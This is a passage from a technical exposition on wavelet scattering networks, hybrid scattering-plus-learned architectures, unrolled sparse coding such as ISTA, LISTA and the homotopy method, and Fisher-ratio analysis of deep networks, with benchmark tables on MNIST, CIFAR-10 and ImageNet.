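A third layer would add little. Bruna and Mallat measured how the energy of photographs, meaning the sum of squared values, is distributed over the orders. With averaging windows of 16 pixels, orders 0, 1 and 2 contained 61.5%, 33.9% and 4.1% of the energy, and order 3 contained 0.16%. Order 2 matters more when the windows are wider, because there is more lost detail to recover. Its share was 22% for windows of 128 pixels. Mallat proved that for suitable wavelets the energies of all orders add up to the energy of the original image.

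### Stability to translation and deformation

A representation that is invariant to translation is easy to find. The Fourier transform splits a signal into waves of different frequencies, and its modulus, the strength of each wave, stays the same when the signal is shifted. However, the modulus changes a lot when the signal is stretched slightly.

If a row of pixels contains a striped pattern of exactly 100 cycles, its Fourier modulus is nonzero only at 100 among the positive frequencies. If the pattern stretches by 1%, only 99 cycles fit in the row, and the modulus is nonzero only at 99. The two moduli do not overlap, so the distance between them is √2 times the norm of either one, as large as the distance between two unrelated striped patterns. For a pattern of 1,000 cycles, a stretch of 0.1% has the same effect. When the shift in frequency is small, the change in the modulus is roughly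 proportional to the stretch times the frequency, so no fixed multiple of the stretch can bound it at every frequency.

Wavelets avoid this problem because their frequency bands widen in proportion to their centre frequency. A Morlet wavelet centred on 100 cycles, with the shape that Bruna and Mallat used, responds strongly to anything from about 50 to 150 cycles. It responds only about 0.1% less strongly to 99 cycles than to 100.

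Mallat's main theorem turns this into a bound. Let τ(u) be the distance and direction by which a deformation moves the point u, so that the deformed image is x_τ(u) = x(u − τ(u)). If the deformation stretches or compresses no part of the image by more than half, then for a transform with m orders (counting order 0),

‖S(x_τ) − S(x)‖ ≤ C m ‖x‖ · ( 2⁻ᴶ‖τ‖ + ‖∇τ‖ · max(log(‖Δτ‖/‖∇τ‖), 1) + ‖Hτ‖ )

The quantities on the right are maxima over the image:

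- ‖τ‖ is the largest displacement.
- ‖∇τ‖ is the strongest local stretch.
- ‖Δτ‖ is the largest difference between the displacements of two points.
- ‖Hτ‖ measures how abruptly the stretch changes from place to place.

The constant C depends on the wavelets but not on the image or the deformation. If the whole image moves by c pixels, only the first term remains, and it is proportional to c/2ᴶ. Doubling the width of the averaging window therefore halves the bound, and Mallat proved that the change tends to zero as the window grows without limit. If the image stretches, the bound depends on the amount of stretching but not on the frequencies in the image, unlike for the Fourier modulus. The theorem does not give a value for C, so it shows how the bound grows with the deformation but not how large the change is for a particular photograph.

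Mallat also showed that a uniform stretch by a small factor s changes the representation by at least about s/2 times the norm of the image, so the linear dependence on the stretch cannot be improved. Other representations may avoid the term ‖Hτ‖. *Group-invariant max filtering* (2022) gives a bound of the same form without it, for a method that records a filter's largest value anywhere in the image instead of an average.

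Complete invariance to deformation would be harmful, because a series of small deformations can turn a handwritten 1 into a 7. Stability is enough, since small deformations then change the representation approximately linearly, and a linear classifier can learn to ignore the directions of these changes.

The transform is also stable to noise, since ‖S(x) − S(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for any two images. Oyallon and Mallat (2014), in *Deep Roto-Translation Scattering for Object Classification*, contrast this with AlexNet, in which a tiny change to the pixels can considerably alter the output. This bound covers only the representation, so a classifier with large weights can still turn a small change in it into a different answer.

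### Digits and textures

Handwritten digits differ mainly in position and in the kind of deformation the theorem covers. Bruna and Mallat tested two classifiers on MNIST. The simpler one computes the average representation of each class and the main directions in which its examples vary, then assigns a new image to the class whose average is closest, ignoring differences along those directions. The other is a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel. The table shows their error rates, in percent, beside those of a convolutional network trained on the same images without extra deformed copies.

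| Training images | Scattering, class averages | Scattering, Gaussian kernel | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 7.18 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.21 |
| 5,000 | 1.03 | 1.4 | 1.52 |
| 20,000 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.53 |

With 300 images, the fixed representation makes about a third fewer errors than the network, which has to learn its filters from those images. With all 60,000, the two differ by 10 errors on the 10,000 test digits. Order 2 is worth the extra computation, because the error with the Gaussian kernel and the full training set was higher, at 0.62%, for orders 0 and 1 alone. The best averaging window was 8 pixels wide, which matches the largest displacements between digits of the same class. On a harder version of MNIST with randomly rotated digits, scattering had an error of 4.4% and a convolutional network 8.8%.

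Scattering also works well on textures. The CUReT collection contains photographs of 61 materials under varying light and viewing angles. With 46 training images per material, class averages on raw pixels had an error of 17%. The error fell to 1% with the Fourier spectrum, 0.5% with scattering up to order 1 and 0.2% with scattering up to order 2. An earlier method with a learned dictionary of texture elements had an error of 1.53%. Order 2 helps because two textures can have identical Fourier spectra and still look different. The spectrum depends only on correlations between pairs of pixels, while coefficients of order 2 also depend on statistics that involve up to four pixel values. For textures the best window covers the whole image, since the position of a thread in a fabric does not matter and more averaging makes the statistics more reliable.

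### Photographs of objects

Photographs of objects vary in more ways, so Oyallon and Mallat adapted the transform by also filtering along the angles. Rotating an image rotates its wavelet outputs and moves each one to the channel of another angle. The list of outputs by angle therefore shifts like a signal, and one can apply wavelets to it. These wavelets measure how the response changes with direction, which helps to distinguish, for instance, a corner from a straight edge.

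Oyallon and Mallat reached 79.9% accuracy on Caltech-101 and 82.3% on CIFAR-10, about the same as the 82.0% that Coates and Ng had obtained on CIFAR-10 with several layers of learned dictionaries. The wavelets are fixed, but the classifier uses the labels to select a subset of the coefficients and then applies a Gaussian kernel, so its output is not just a weighted sum of the coefficients.

On ImageNet, the scattering transform gives much lower accuracy than learned networks. A linear classifier on scattering coefficients reaches 26.1% top-1 accuracy. Zarka and colleagues replaced the linear classifier with AlexNet's, which has two hidden layers of 4,096 units each, and obtained 42.0% top-1 and 65.3% top-5. The complete AlexNet reaches 79.1% top-5. Both models use the same kind of classifier, so the 13.8-point gap in top-5 accuracy comes from the layers below it.

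The gap arises because scattering coefficients keep too much information, not too little. One can reconstruct a good copy of an image from them. The transform handles translation and small deformations, but Zarka and colleagues point out that most of the variation in complex photographs comes from the structure of patterns and from background clutter. Two chairs may have different numbers of legs, and no small deformation turns one into the other. A dog may stand on grass or on a carpet, and since the transform preserves the energy of an image, the texture of the background remains in the representation. Removing that texture without also removing the differences between classes requires knowing the classes.

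Adding more fixed layers does not solve this. *Generic Deep Networks with Wavelet Scattering* (2013) found that a third wavelet layer did not reduce errors on the Caltech datasets, and concluded that later filters would have to be learned.

Fisher vectors with a linear classifier reach 54.3% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, twice the figure for scattering, although the SIFT descriptors they use have no counterpart to second-order scattering coefficients. Part of the difference is that Fisher vectors use about 20,000 descriptors per image, whereas the scattering transform in these experiments describes 196 positions. Fisher vectors also use a dictionary, and Zarka and colleagues later added a learned one to the scattering transform.

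### How many labellings can a scattering network separate?

Theorems about stability say little about classification, because a representation that maps every image to zero is perfectly stable. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks*, therefore study how many ways of labelling a set of images a linear classifier can reproduce from the network's output. They use a classical result by Thomas Cover. Suppose a representation has M numbers and N images are in general position, which means that no M or fewer of their representations are linearly dependent. Then the number of two-class labellings that a linear classifier without a bias can reproduce is

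2 · [ C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, M−1) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Four images with two features each have 2 · (1 + 3) = 8 separable labellings out of 16. In general, the share is exactly one half when N = 2M, and for large M it drops from nearly all to almost none around that point. Häberle and Bölcskei define the separation capacity of a representation as the largest number of images for which at least half of all labellings remain separable.

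The capacity is 2M if the features are in general position for almost every set of images. Otherwise it is lower, and in a scattering network it can be much lower, for example if all the outputs lie in a low-dimensional subspace. Häberle and Bölcskei found that the capacity depends largely on how the frequencies covered by the filters interact with the nonlinear function, and that pooling generally lowers it. For signals on a circular grid, they recommend non-polynomial nonlinear functions and filters whose frequencies do not form a regular pattern, such as every fourth frequency. The network should reach its full number of dimensions within the first few layers.

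Real images occupy only a small part of the space of possible inputs, as the patch experiments of Thiry and colleagues suggested. In *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks on Low-Dimensional Datasets* (2026), Häberle and Bölcskei therefore adapt the theory to data with few intrinsic dimensions. The filters should overlap with the data on enough frequencies, and certain matrices that combine the filters with the geometry of the data should be well-conditioned, meaning they do not shrink some directions much more than others. This version assumes a power function as the nonlinearity and no pooling, so it does not cover Mallat's transform, which uses a modulus and averaging.

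These results do not explain the accuracy on ImageNet. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 245,196 scattering coefficients with J = 4 and L = 8, so the capacity is at most about 490,000 images, fewer than the 1.2 million in the training set. But capacity measures how many given images a classifier can fit when their labels are arbitrary. Real labels are far from arbitrary, and validation accuracy depends on new images. The theory is more useful for finding designs that waste features.

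### Hybrid networks

If mathematics can handle translation and small deformations, a network could use fixed wavelets for them and learn only the rest. Oyallon, Belilovsky and Zagoruyko (2017) tested this on ImageNet in *Scaling the Scattering Transform*. With J = 4, the transform turns an image into 14 × 14 positions with 1,251 channels each, and the coefficients at each position describe a window of about 16 × 16 pixels. Three learned layers of 1,024 units then process each position separately, with the same weights. These layers are 1 × 1 convolutions, which Oyallon and colleagues call the shared local encoder. Fully connected layers then combine all positions to produce the class scores.

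| Model | Fitted to the labels | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattering | Linear classifier | 26.1% | – |
| Scattering | Classifier with two hidden layers | 42.0% | 65.3% |
| Fisher vectors from SIFT | Linear classifier | 54.3% | 74.3% |
| Fisher vectors from SIFT | Fully connected layers | 55.6% | 78.4% |
| AlexNet (as tested by Oyallon and colleagues) | All layers | 56.9% | 80.1% |
| Scattering with shared local encoder | Encoder and fully connected layers | 57.0% | 79.6% |
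| Scattering with shortened ResNet | All layers above the wavelets | – | 88.6% |

The hybrid matches AlexNet, although AlexNet's filters cover 32 pixels in its second layer and more in later ones. This level of accuracy is therefore possible when only the last layers combine information from distant parts of the image. That fits the BagNet results, where a deep network that encoded only small patches also matched AlexNet. With learned layers on top of both, scattering is only 1.4 points ahead of Fisher vectors in top-1 accuracy.

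An experiment on Caltech-101 measures how much the encoder contributes. A linear classifier trained on 30 images per class reached 62.8% accuracy on the raw scattering coefficients. On the outputs of the first, second and third layers of the encoder, which had been trained on ImageNet, it reached 76.5%, 80.1% and 82.9%. The first layer's inputs have known scales and angles, so Oyallon and colleagues could examine how its weights vary with the angle. They found that the layer makes the representation more invariant to local rotations, which partly explains what it does. The inputs to the other two layers have no such order, and what those layers compute is still unexplained.

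The most accurate hybrid feeds the transform's output into a shortened ResNet. With 10 layers instead of 18, it has a top-5 error of 11.4%, similar to that of ResNet-18. A network can therefore do without learned early filters, but most of the accuracy still comes from a learned network that is as hard to analyse as any other.

Hybrids are most useful when labels are scarce. On small subsets of CIFAR-10 and on STL-10, a photograph dataset with few labels, they were more accurate than comparable networks with every layer trained. The MNIST results above show the same pattern. The fixed layers have no weights to learn, so a small training set is needed only for the layers above them.

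Training on ImageNet also required a much faster implementation. In *Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning*, Oyallon, Zagoruyko and colleagues (2018) reordered the calculation so that a graphics processor can discard intermediate results early. For 128 colour images of 256 × 256 pixels and two scales, the computing time fell from 160 seconds to 0.71.

### Scattering in science today

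Current vision models perform far better than these hybrids on ImageNet, and fixed scattering is now used mostly in science and engineering, where training data are often limited. Chemists and mathematicians have used it to predict the energies of molecules from images of their electron density. *Bayesian Scattering* (Fichera, Ivkovic and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers have also combined it with kernel regression to forecast solar radiation, measure the thickness of metal and locate impacts in composite materials.

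Fichera and colleagues propose the transform as a standard baseline for estimating uncertainty. Their method feeds scattering coefficients into a Gaussian process, which predicts in the same way as kernel regression and adds an error bar that typically widens for inputs unlike the training data. They tested it on images that differ systematically from the training images:

- Skin lesions: predict the number of lesion pixels, with training images from Austria and test images from Australia.
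- Tissue samples: predict the number of pixels that belong to cell nuclei, with test images from a different institution.
- Satellite images: predict the wealth of places in African countries that are missing from the training data.

For comparison, they trained the same kind of Gaussian process on the frozen representations of two pretrained networks, ConvNeXt and DINOv2 (the predecessor of DINOv3). The table shows the typical size of the prediction errors (the root mean squared error) after training on the full datasets of 6,592 to 11,797 images.

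| Representation | Skin lesions | Tissue samples | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial baseline | 817 | 623 | 0.90 |
| Scattering | 540 | 375 | 0.56 |
| ConvNeXt (3.7 million parameters) | 515 | 451 | 0.50 |
| ConvNeXt (88 million parameters) | 556 | 481 | 0.50 |
| DINOv2 (largest version tested) | 687 | 392 | 0.49 |

Scattering is competitive on the two medical tasks and clearly worse on satellite images. Experiments by Fichera and colleagues suggest that the Gaussian process matters more for sensible uncertainty estimates than the fixed features do, although the researchers argue that fixed features help because they cannot overfit the training images. When they trained small neural networks on scattering coefficients to predict skin lesions from 1,000 images, the networks were slightly more accurate than the Gaussian process (an error of 512 against 543) but severely overconfident. The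 networks' negative log-likelihood, which penalises confident mistakes and should be low, was 18.6, against 1.34 for the Gaussian process.

The transform still needs some tuning. On skin lesions, the error rose from 543 to 584 when the number of scales increased from 3 to 5. Such settings for a Gaussian process are usually chosen by how well the model accounts for the training data, but this was a poor guide to accuracy on the shifted test images.

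The last experiment used the method to search for molecules with a desired property. Starting from 50 random molecules, it selected 50 more, one at a time, based on its predictions and their uncertainty. For flat molecules, it came close to the best available candidate after about 10 selections, somewhat sooner than Uni-Mol, a network pretrained specifically on molecules. For three-dimensional molecules, the two performed about equally well.

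## One learned dictionary on top of the scattering transform

Zarka and colleagues added sparse coding in a learned dictionary, a single operation that mathematicians already understand well, to remove the irrelevant background texture that the scattering transform preserves. A sparse code is the solution of an optimisation problem, so their network needs layers that solve this problem for every image.

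### Computing a sparse code by iteration

The standard method is the iterative soft thresholding algorithm (ISTA), which starts with all weights at zero. In each iteration, it takes the part of the signal that the current code fails to reconstruct, computes its inner product with every atom and adds a fraction ε of the results to the weights. This lowers the reconstruction error. It then subtracts a small threshold from each weight, which lowers the ℓ1 penalty, and sets negative weights to zero. For nonnegative codes, one iteration is

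αₙ₊₁ = ρ(αₙ + εDᵗ(x − Dαₙ) − ελ)

where ρ is the rectifier and Dᵗ is the transpose of D. A safe value for ε is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of DᵗD.

The background example uses the signal (1, 1), two axis atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), a diagonal atom (1, 1)/√2, and λ = 0.1. The largest eigenvalue is 2, so ε = 0.5. The inner products of the signal with the atoms are 1, 1 and 1.414. The first iteration halves them and subtracts 0.05 from each.

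| Iteration | Weight of (1, 0) | Weight of (0, 1) | Weight of (1, 1)/√2 | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.657 | (0.915, 0.915) |
| 2 | 0.443 | 0.443 | 0.667 | (0.915, 0.915) |
| 3 | 0.435 | 0.435 | 0.678 | (0.915, 0.915) |
| 62 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 1.289 | (0.915, 0.915) |
| 63 | 0 | 0 | 1.299 | (0.919, 0.919) |
| Solution | 0 | 0 | 1.314 | (0.929, 0.929) |

After one iteration the reconstruction is almost as good as the final one, but the code uses all three atoms. ISTA then needs 62 more iterations to move the weight from the axis atoms to the diagonal one. Once the code no longer uses the axis atoms, each iteration halves the remaining error. According to *Theoretical Perspectives on Deep Learning Methods in Inverse Problems* (2022), ISTA generally converges slowly until it has settled on a set of atoms.

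A faster version, FISTA, adds momentum. Before each iteration, it moves the weights a little further in the direction of their last change. The upper bound on its error after n iterations shrinks like 1/n² instead of 1/n.

### From iterations to layers

Rearranging the formula for ISTA shows why it resembles a neural network:

αₙ₊₁ = ρ((I − εDᵗD)αₙ + εDᵗx − ελ)

Each iteration forms weighted sums of the previous code and the signal, adds a bias of −ελ and applies a rectifier. Ten iterations are therefore a ten-layer network in which every layer has the same weights and receives the signal x. The matrix I − εDᵗD makes similar atoms compete. In the example, it multiplies the diagonal atom's coefficient by −0.354 in the sum for each axis atom.

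In 2010, Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun proposed keeping this structure but training the matrices. Their network, LISTA (learned ISTA), replaces I − εDᵗD, εDᵗ and the threshold with free parameters. *Loss Function Design for Deep Unfolded Sparse Signal Recovery* (2025) explains that they trained it to match the output of an accurate conventional algorithm, because a signal has no "true" sparse code to use as a target. Turning iterations into trainable layers is now known as unrolling. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) traces a family of later networks to this idea, and researchers have since built transformers with sparse coding layers.

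*Theoretical Linear Convergence of Unfolded ISTA and its Practical Weights and Thresholds* (2018) reports that trained, unfolded versions of ISTA with 10 to 20 layers match ISTA's accuracy with 10 to 100 times fewer iterations on new signals from the same distribution as the training signals. The paper also proves that some weights make the error shrink by a constant factor per layer, but training may not find them.

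A later variant, ALISTA, computes one matrix in advance from the dictionary and trains only the step sizes and thresholds. *Algorithm Unfolding for Block-sparse and MMV Problems with Reduced Training Overhead* (2022) describes this matrix as performing as well as learned ones, but *Learning step sizes for unfolded sparse coding* (2019) reports a setting in which ALISTA failed.

### The forward pass as a crude pursuit

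Gregor and LeCun built a network from a sparse coding algorithm. Papyan, Romano and Elad (2016), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding*, went in the other direction and interpreted ordinary convolutional networks as sparse coding algorithms. They assume that an image x is a sparse combination of small patterns placed at different positions, that the code of this combination is itself a sparse combination of patterns from another dictionary, and so on:

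x = D₁Γ₁, Γ₁ = D₂Γ₂, …, with every Γᵢ sparse

The task is to recover the codes Γᵢ from x. Researchers call an algorithm for this kind of task a pursuit. The simplest one computes inner products with the atoms and applies a threshold, layer by layer. For two layers and nonnegative codes, this gives

Γ̂₂ = ρ(D₂ᵗ ρ(D₁ᵗx − β₁) − β₂)

which is exactly the computation in a two-layer convolutional network with filters D₁ and D₂ and biases −β₁ and −β₂.

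Papyan and colleagues then proved that the codes in this model are unique if every neighbourhood in every layer has fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) nonzero weights. Here μ is the coherence, the largest inner product between two atoms, and a neighbourhood is the set of atoms that overlap a given patch. For μ = 0.1, each neighbourhood can have at most five nonzero weights. Because the limit applies to each neighbourhood separately, the total number of nonzero weights can grow with the size of the image.

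The forward pass recovers the right atoms under a stricter condition. Without noise, the number of nonzero weights must be below ½(1 + r/μ), where r is the ratio of the smallest nonzero weight to the largest. If μ = 0.1 and the largest weight is ten times the smallest, the limit is 1, so no nonzero code meets the condition. Even when the condition holds, the recovered weights are slightly wrong, because thresholding shrinks them and ignores overlaps between atoms.

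Solving the full ℓ1 problem in each layer, for example with several ISTA iterations, removes both limitations. Papyan and colleagues proved that this method recovers the exact codes of a noise-free image if those codes meet the uniqueness condition. For noisy images, the error bound grows by a factor of 7.5√k per layer, where k is the largest number of nonzero weights in a patch. With k = 4, the bound after three layers is 3,375 times the noise.

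The theorems apply only to images that fit the model, and it is not obvious that any do. Sulam, Papyan and colleagues (*Multi-Layer Convolutional Sparse Modeling*, 2017) pointed out that none do if the dictionaries are random, because D₂Γ₂ then has no zeros, however sparse Γ₂ is. The atoms of the deeper dictionaries must also be sparse. On MNIST, the researchers learned dictionaries whose deeper two layers were 99% and 99.8% zeros, with atoms that looked like digits or parts of digits. A linear classifier on the codes had an error of 1.15%.

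They also generated digits from the learned model, added noise and tried to recover the codes. Working layer by layer, as a forward pass does, they found only a small fraction of the correct atoms, even with a better algorithm than thresholding. Estimating the deepest code first and computing the others from it gave nearly perfect results. This weakens the interpretation of a forward pass as a pursuit, because mistakes in the first layer make it hard to recover the deeper codes.

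*On Multi-Layer Basis Pursuit, Efficient Algorithms and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) tested whether a better pursuit also improves classification. Its method, ML-ISTA, updates the codes of all layers together in each iteration. One iteration is an ordinary convolutional network, and more iterations make the network deeper without adding parameters. The table gives the accuracy of several versions on three small datasets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers).

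| Network | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forward pass | 98.78% | 92.44% | 79.00% |
| Several iterations in one layer at a time | 99.19% | 93.42% | 80.73% |
| ML-ISTA | 99.10% | 93.52% | 82.93% |
| Same depth as ML-ISTA, all filters free | 98.89% | 94.06% | 81.48% |

On CIFAR-10, extra iterations raised accuracy by 3.9 points, and giving each iteration its own filters made the result worse even though it added parameters. The algorithm's structure therefore seems useful in itself. However, these networks were small and trained without common techniques such as dropout, and the best result was well below AlexNet's 89.1%. For CIFAR-10, the classifier on top of the codes was also a three-layer convolutional network, which the sparse model does not explain.

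### The sparse scattering network

Zarka and colleagues object that networks with several dictionaries offer no evidence that their layers compute optimal sparse codes. They use only one dictionary, which they apply to scattering coefficients because the wavelets already handle translations and small deformations. An image passes through five stages:

1. The scattering transform turns the image into 14 × 14 positions with 1,539 numbers each. There are more channels than in the hybrid networks of Oyallon and colleagues because the first order records four phases of each wavelet instead of a modulus.
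2. A linear operator L, a convolution with 3 × 3 filters, reduces the 1,539 channels to 256. It has 3.5 million weights.
3. At each position, 12 layers compute a nonnegative sparse code α of the resulting vector β in a dictionary of 2,048 atoms. All 12 layers share the dictionary's 0.5 million weights.
4. The network normalises the codes and averages them over windows of 5 × 5 positions.
5. A classifier like AlexNet's, with two hidden layers, computes the class scores.

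A dictionary that reconstructs images well may not separate classes well. Mairal, Bach and Ponce therefore proposed task-driven dictionary learning in 2011, which chooses the atoms to minimise the classification loss. Zarka and colleagues follow this approach, using backpropagation through all 12 layers to adjust D, L, the final threshold λ\* and the classifier together. This training problem is not convex.

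ISTA would need too many layers, so the network uses a homotopy method. It starts with a threshold λ_max so high that no atom passes and lowers it by a constant factor γ in each iteration:

αₙ = ρ(αₙ₋₁ + Dᵗ(β − Dαₙ₋₁) − λₙ), with λₙ = λ_max γ⁻ⁿ

On the three-atom example, the threshold falls from 1.02 to 0.1 over eight iterations. Only the diagonal atom has an inner product with the signal above 1.02, so the first code is (0, 0, 0.40). The next two are (0, 0, 0.68) and (0, 0, 0.89). The axis atoms never enter, because the diagonal atom explains more of the signal at each iteration, which keeps their inner products with the residual below the falling threshold. The eighth code, (0, 0, 1.314), is the exact solution, whereas ISTA still used all three atoms after 62 iterations. With fewer than eight iterations, the first threshold would be below 1 and the axis atoms would also enter the code.

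### The convergence theorem

Zarka and colleagues proved that the homotopy method converges quickly under certain conditions. Their theorem covers a more general network in which a matrix W replaces D in the term Dᵗ(β − Dαₙ₋₁), with each column of W scaled so that its inner product with the corresponding atom is 1 in absolute value. Let μ̃ be the largest inner product between a column of W and a different atom. If W = D, this is the ordinary coherence μ. Suppose the sparsest code α⁰ that approximates β within a given error has s nonzero weights. If

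sμ̃ < ½

and γ lies between 1 and 1/(2sμ̃), then every αₙ uses only atoms that α⁰ also uses, and no weight differs from its value in α⁰ by more than 2λ_max γ⁻ⁿ. This holds until the threshold reaches a minimum λ\* that depends on the approximation error. For s = 5 and μ̃ = 0.05, one can choose γ = 1.5, and after 12 iterations the bound is 1.5% of λ_max.

The proof is by induction on the iterations, assuming that αₙ uses only correct atoms and that each weight is within 2λₙ of its correct value.

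- For an atom outside α⁰, the errors of the other weights contribute at most 2sμ̃λₙ to the input of the rectifier. The part of β that α⁰ leaves out contributes at most (1 − 2γsμ̃)λₙ₊₁. Since λₙ = γλₙ₊₁, the total is at most λₙ₊₁. This is the threshold, so the atom's weight stays at zero.
- For an atom in α⁰, the same contributions change the weight by at most λₙ₊₁, and subtracting the threshold changes it by another λₙ₊₁. The new weight is therefore within 2λₙ₊₁ of the correct one.

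### Results on ImageNet

The table shows top-1 accuracy on ImageNet for different inputs to the classifier.

| Input to the classifier | Linear classifier | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Scattering coefficients | 26.1% | 42.0% |
| Reconstruction Dα | – | 56.9% |
| Sparse code α | 51.6% | 59.2% |
| Output of the network with W trained separately | – | 62.8% |
| AlexNet's convolutional layers | – | 56.5% |

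With one learned dictionary, the network is 2.7 points more accurate than AlexNet and also beats the earlier hybrid with three learned layers, which reached 57.0%. Removing the operator L, or replacing it with a projection computed without labels, lowers top-5 accuracy by less than 2 points, while removing the sparse code lowers it by almost 16.

Only about 4% of the weights in the codes are nonzero, or roughly 82 of the 2,048 at each position. The part of β that the reconstruction Dα leaves out has about half the norm of β. Zarka and colleagues describe this as removing nearly half of the energy, but it is about a quarter if energy means the sum of squares. The classifier is much more accurate on Dα than on the scattering coefficients, so most of the missing part must be clutter that differs between images of the same class.

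The classifier's two hidden layers add 7.6 points of accuracy, and sparse coding does not explain what they compute. With a linear classifier, the sparse code is less accurate than the much longer Fisher vectors, which reached 54.3%, although that figure comes from averaging several models.

### How much the theory explains

The theorem requires sμ < 0.5, but Zarka and colleagues measured sμ ≈ 60 in the trained network. With 82 nonzero weights, this corresponds to a coherence of about 0.73, so some pairs of atoms are very similar.

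Better training could not close this gap, because the Welch bound implies that any 2,048 atoms in 256 dimensions have a coherence of at least 0.058. The same limit applies to μ̃ for any W, so the condition can hold only for codes with at most eight nonzero weights, a tenth of the number the network uses.

The method converges anyway. After 12 iterations, its squared error relative to the optimal code was 0.02, compared with 0.23 for FISTA and 0.45 for ISTA. Zarka and colleagues explain that the condition comes from a crude upper bound in the proof and is not necessary. Experiments therefore show that the network computes sparse codes, but nobody has proved it for dictionaries like this one. The theorem also takes the dictionary as given, so it doesn't explain why training finds a good one or why the trained network works on new images.

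The last experiment trained W separately from D, as LISTA does. Top-1 accuracy rose by 3.6 points to 62.8%, but the network no longer computed a sparse code in the dictionary D. The objective ½‖β − Dα‖² + λ\*‖α‖₁ did not approach its minimum, and sμ̃ rose to about 300. When W = D, each layer moves the code in the direction that reduces the reconstruction error fastest. A separately trained W does not have this property, so the layers become ordinary trained layers with an unusual arrangement of connections. ALISTA's way of choosing W would avoid this, but Zarka and colleagues considered it too computationally demanding.

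### Sparse coding layers inside a ResNet

Other researchers have put sparse coding into more accurate networks. *Revisiting Sparse Convolutional Model for Visual Recognition* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2022) replaced the first convolutional layer of ResNet-18 with a layer that runs two FISTA iterations on a convolutional dictionary. The resulting network, SDNet-18, reached 69.5% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, against 69.0% for a ResNet-18 trained the same way. Replacing every convolutional layer gave 69.4%. An earlier design, SCN, reached 70.4% by solving a separate sparse coding problem for each patch, but it trained at 51 images per second, compared with 1,800 for SDNet-18.

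Sparse coding also has a parameter, λ, with a known meaning. According to a theorem that Dai and colleagues cite, a sufficiently sparse code stays close to the correct one if λ grows in proportion to the noise. They therefore raised λ after training when test images were noisy. They chose its value by adding noise of the same type to the training images and fitting a line relating the best λ to the reconstruction error. On CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, raising λ increased accuracy from 50.6% to 64.9%, compared with 44.4% for ResNet-18.

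They also tested images with small changes designed to cause mistakes. Adjusting λ raised accuracy on these images from 0.11% to 35.18%. But they designed the changes for the network with its original λ, so an attacker who knew the new value might do better.

Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Adaptive Convolutional Sparse Coding via Information Bottleneck for Robust Visual Representation*, train a separate λ for each layer along with the other parameters. Their network, TA-CSC, can later use 100 unlabelled examples to adjust these values to noisy images.

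| Network | ImageNet top-1 | CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise | Same, after adjusting λ | ImageNet training speed (images per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.0% | 44.4% | – | 2,100 |
| SDNet-18, first layer replaced | 69.5% | 50.6% | 64.9% | 1,800 |
| TA-CSC, first layer replaced | 71.1% | 51.6% | 66.8% | 1,689 |
| TA-CSC, all convolutional layers replaced | 72.5% | 54.0% | 68.3% | 153 |

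The learned values of λ are generally larger in later layers, so the network discards more of its input there. Qin and colleagues interpret this as keeping only the information relevant to the task, but acknowledge that their support for this interpretation is mainly empirical.

These networks are more accurate than the sparse scattering network but harder to analyse. If only the first layer is a sparse coding layer, the rest is an ordinary ResNet, and if all the layers are, the network is again a cascade of dictionaries, the design Zarka and colleagues objected to. Two FISTA iterations are also unlikely to give an accurate sparse code, since 12 still left a relative error of 0.23 on the scattering dictionary. Dai and colleagues found that going from two iterations to eight raised SDNet-18's accuracy on clean ImageNet images by only 0.3 points, so classification does not seem to depend much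 on solving the sparse coding problem precisely. The extra iterations helped more on images with impulse noise, raising accuracy from 22.0% to 25.7%.

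## Scattering networks that learn at every scale

The sparse scattering network learns its dictionary only after the last wavelet layer, so it cannot recover information that the fixed wavelet layers lost at smaller scales. In *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks*, Zarka, Guth and Mallat (2020) instead placed learned matrices between the wavelet layers. Their network matches ResNet-18 on ImageNet with a linear classifier, and they give a mathematical reason for each kind of nonlinear operation in it.

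### The Fisher ratio

A linear classifier works well if the average representations of the classes lie far apart and the examples of each class stay close to their average. The Fisher ratio measures both properties together. Let μ_c be the mean representation of class c, after subtracting the overall mean, and let Σ_W be the covariance matrix within a class, averaged over all C classes. The ratio is

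(1/C) Σ_c μ_cᵀ Σ_W⁻¹ μ_c

Suppose the representation is a single number and there are two classes, with means −1 and 1 and a variance of 1 each. The ratio is then 1. Moving the means to −2 and 2 raises it to 4, as does reducing the variances to ¼ instead. Multiplying the representation by a matrix cannot raise the ratio, so only a nonlinear operation can improve it.

### Separating the class means

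If weighted sums of a representation Φ(x) can recover the input x, every linear classifier on x can be rewritten as a linear classifier on Φ(x). The best linear classifier on Φ(x) therefore makes no more errors than the best one on x. Zarka and colleagues proved that the Fisher ratio cannot fall either.

A rectifier normally destroys information because it replaces negative numbers with zero. But if a matrix F is sign-invariant, meaning that it contains the negative of each of its rows, the layer outputs both max(u, 0) and max(−u, 0) for each weighted sum u, and their difference is u. The researchers also require F to be a tight frame, which means that FᵀF is the identity matrix, and they give all its rows the same length. Multiplying by F is then like rotating the input inside a space with more dimensions. With such a matrix, the rectifier never makes the classes harder to separate, whatever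 the data.

How much it helps depends on the data and on F. Consider two classes of points in a plane, both Gaussian and centred on the origin. Class A has a standard deviation of 3 horizontally and 1 vertically, and class B has 1 horizontally and 3 vertically. The two means are equal, so the Fisher ratio is 0, and even the best straight line classifies only 62% of the points correctly. For a zero-mean Gaussian variable with standard deviation s, the average of max(z, 0) is s/√(2π), or about 0.4s. Rectifying the horizontal coordinate h, the vertical coordinate v and their negatives therefore gives these means:

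| | max(h, 0) | max(−h, 0) | max(v, 0) | max(−v, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
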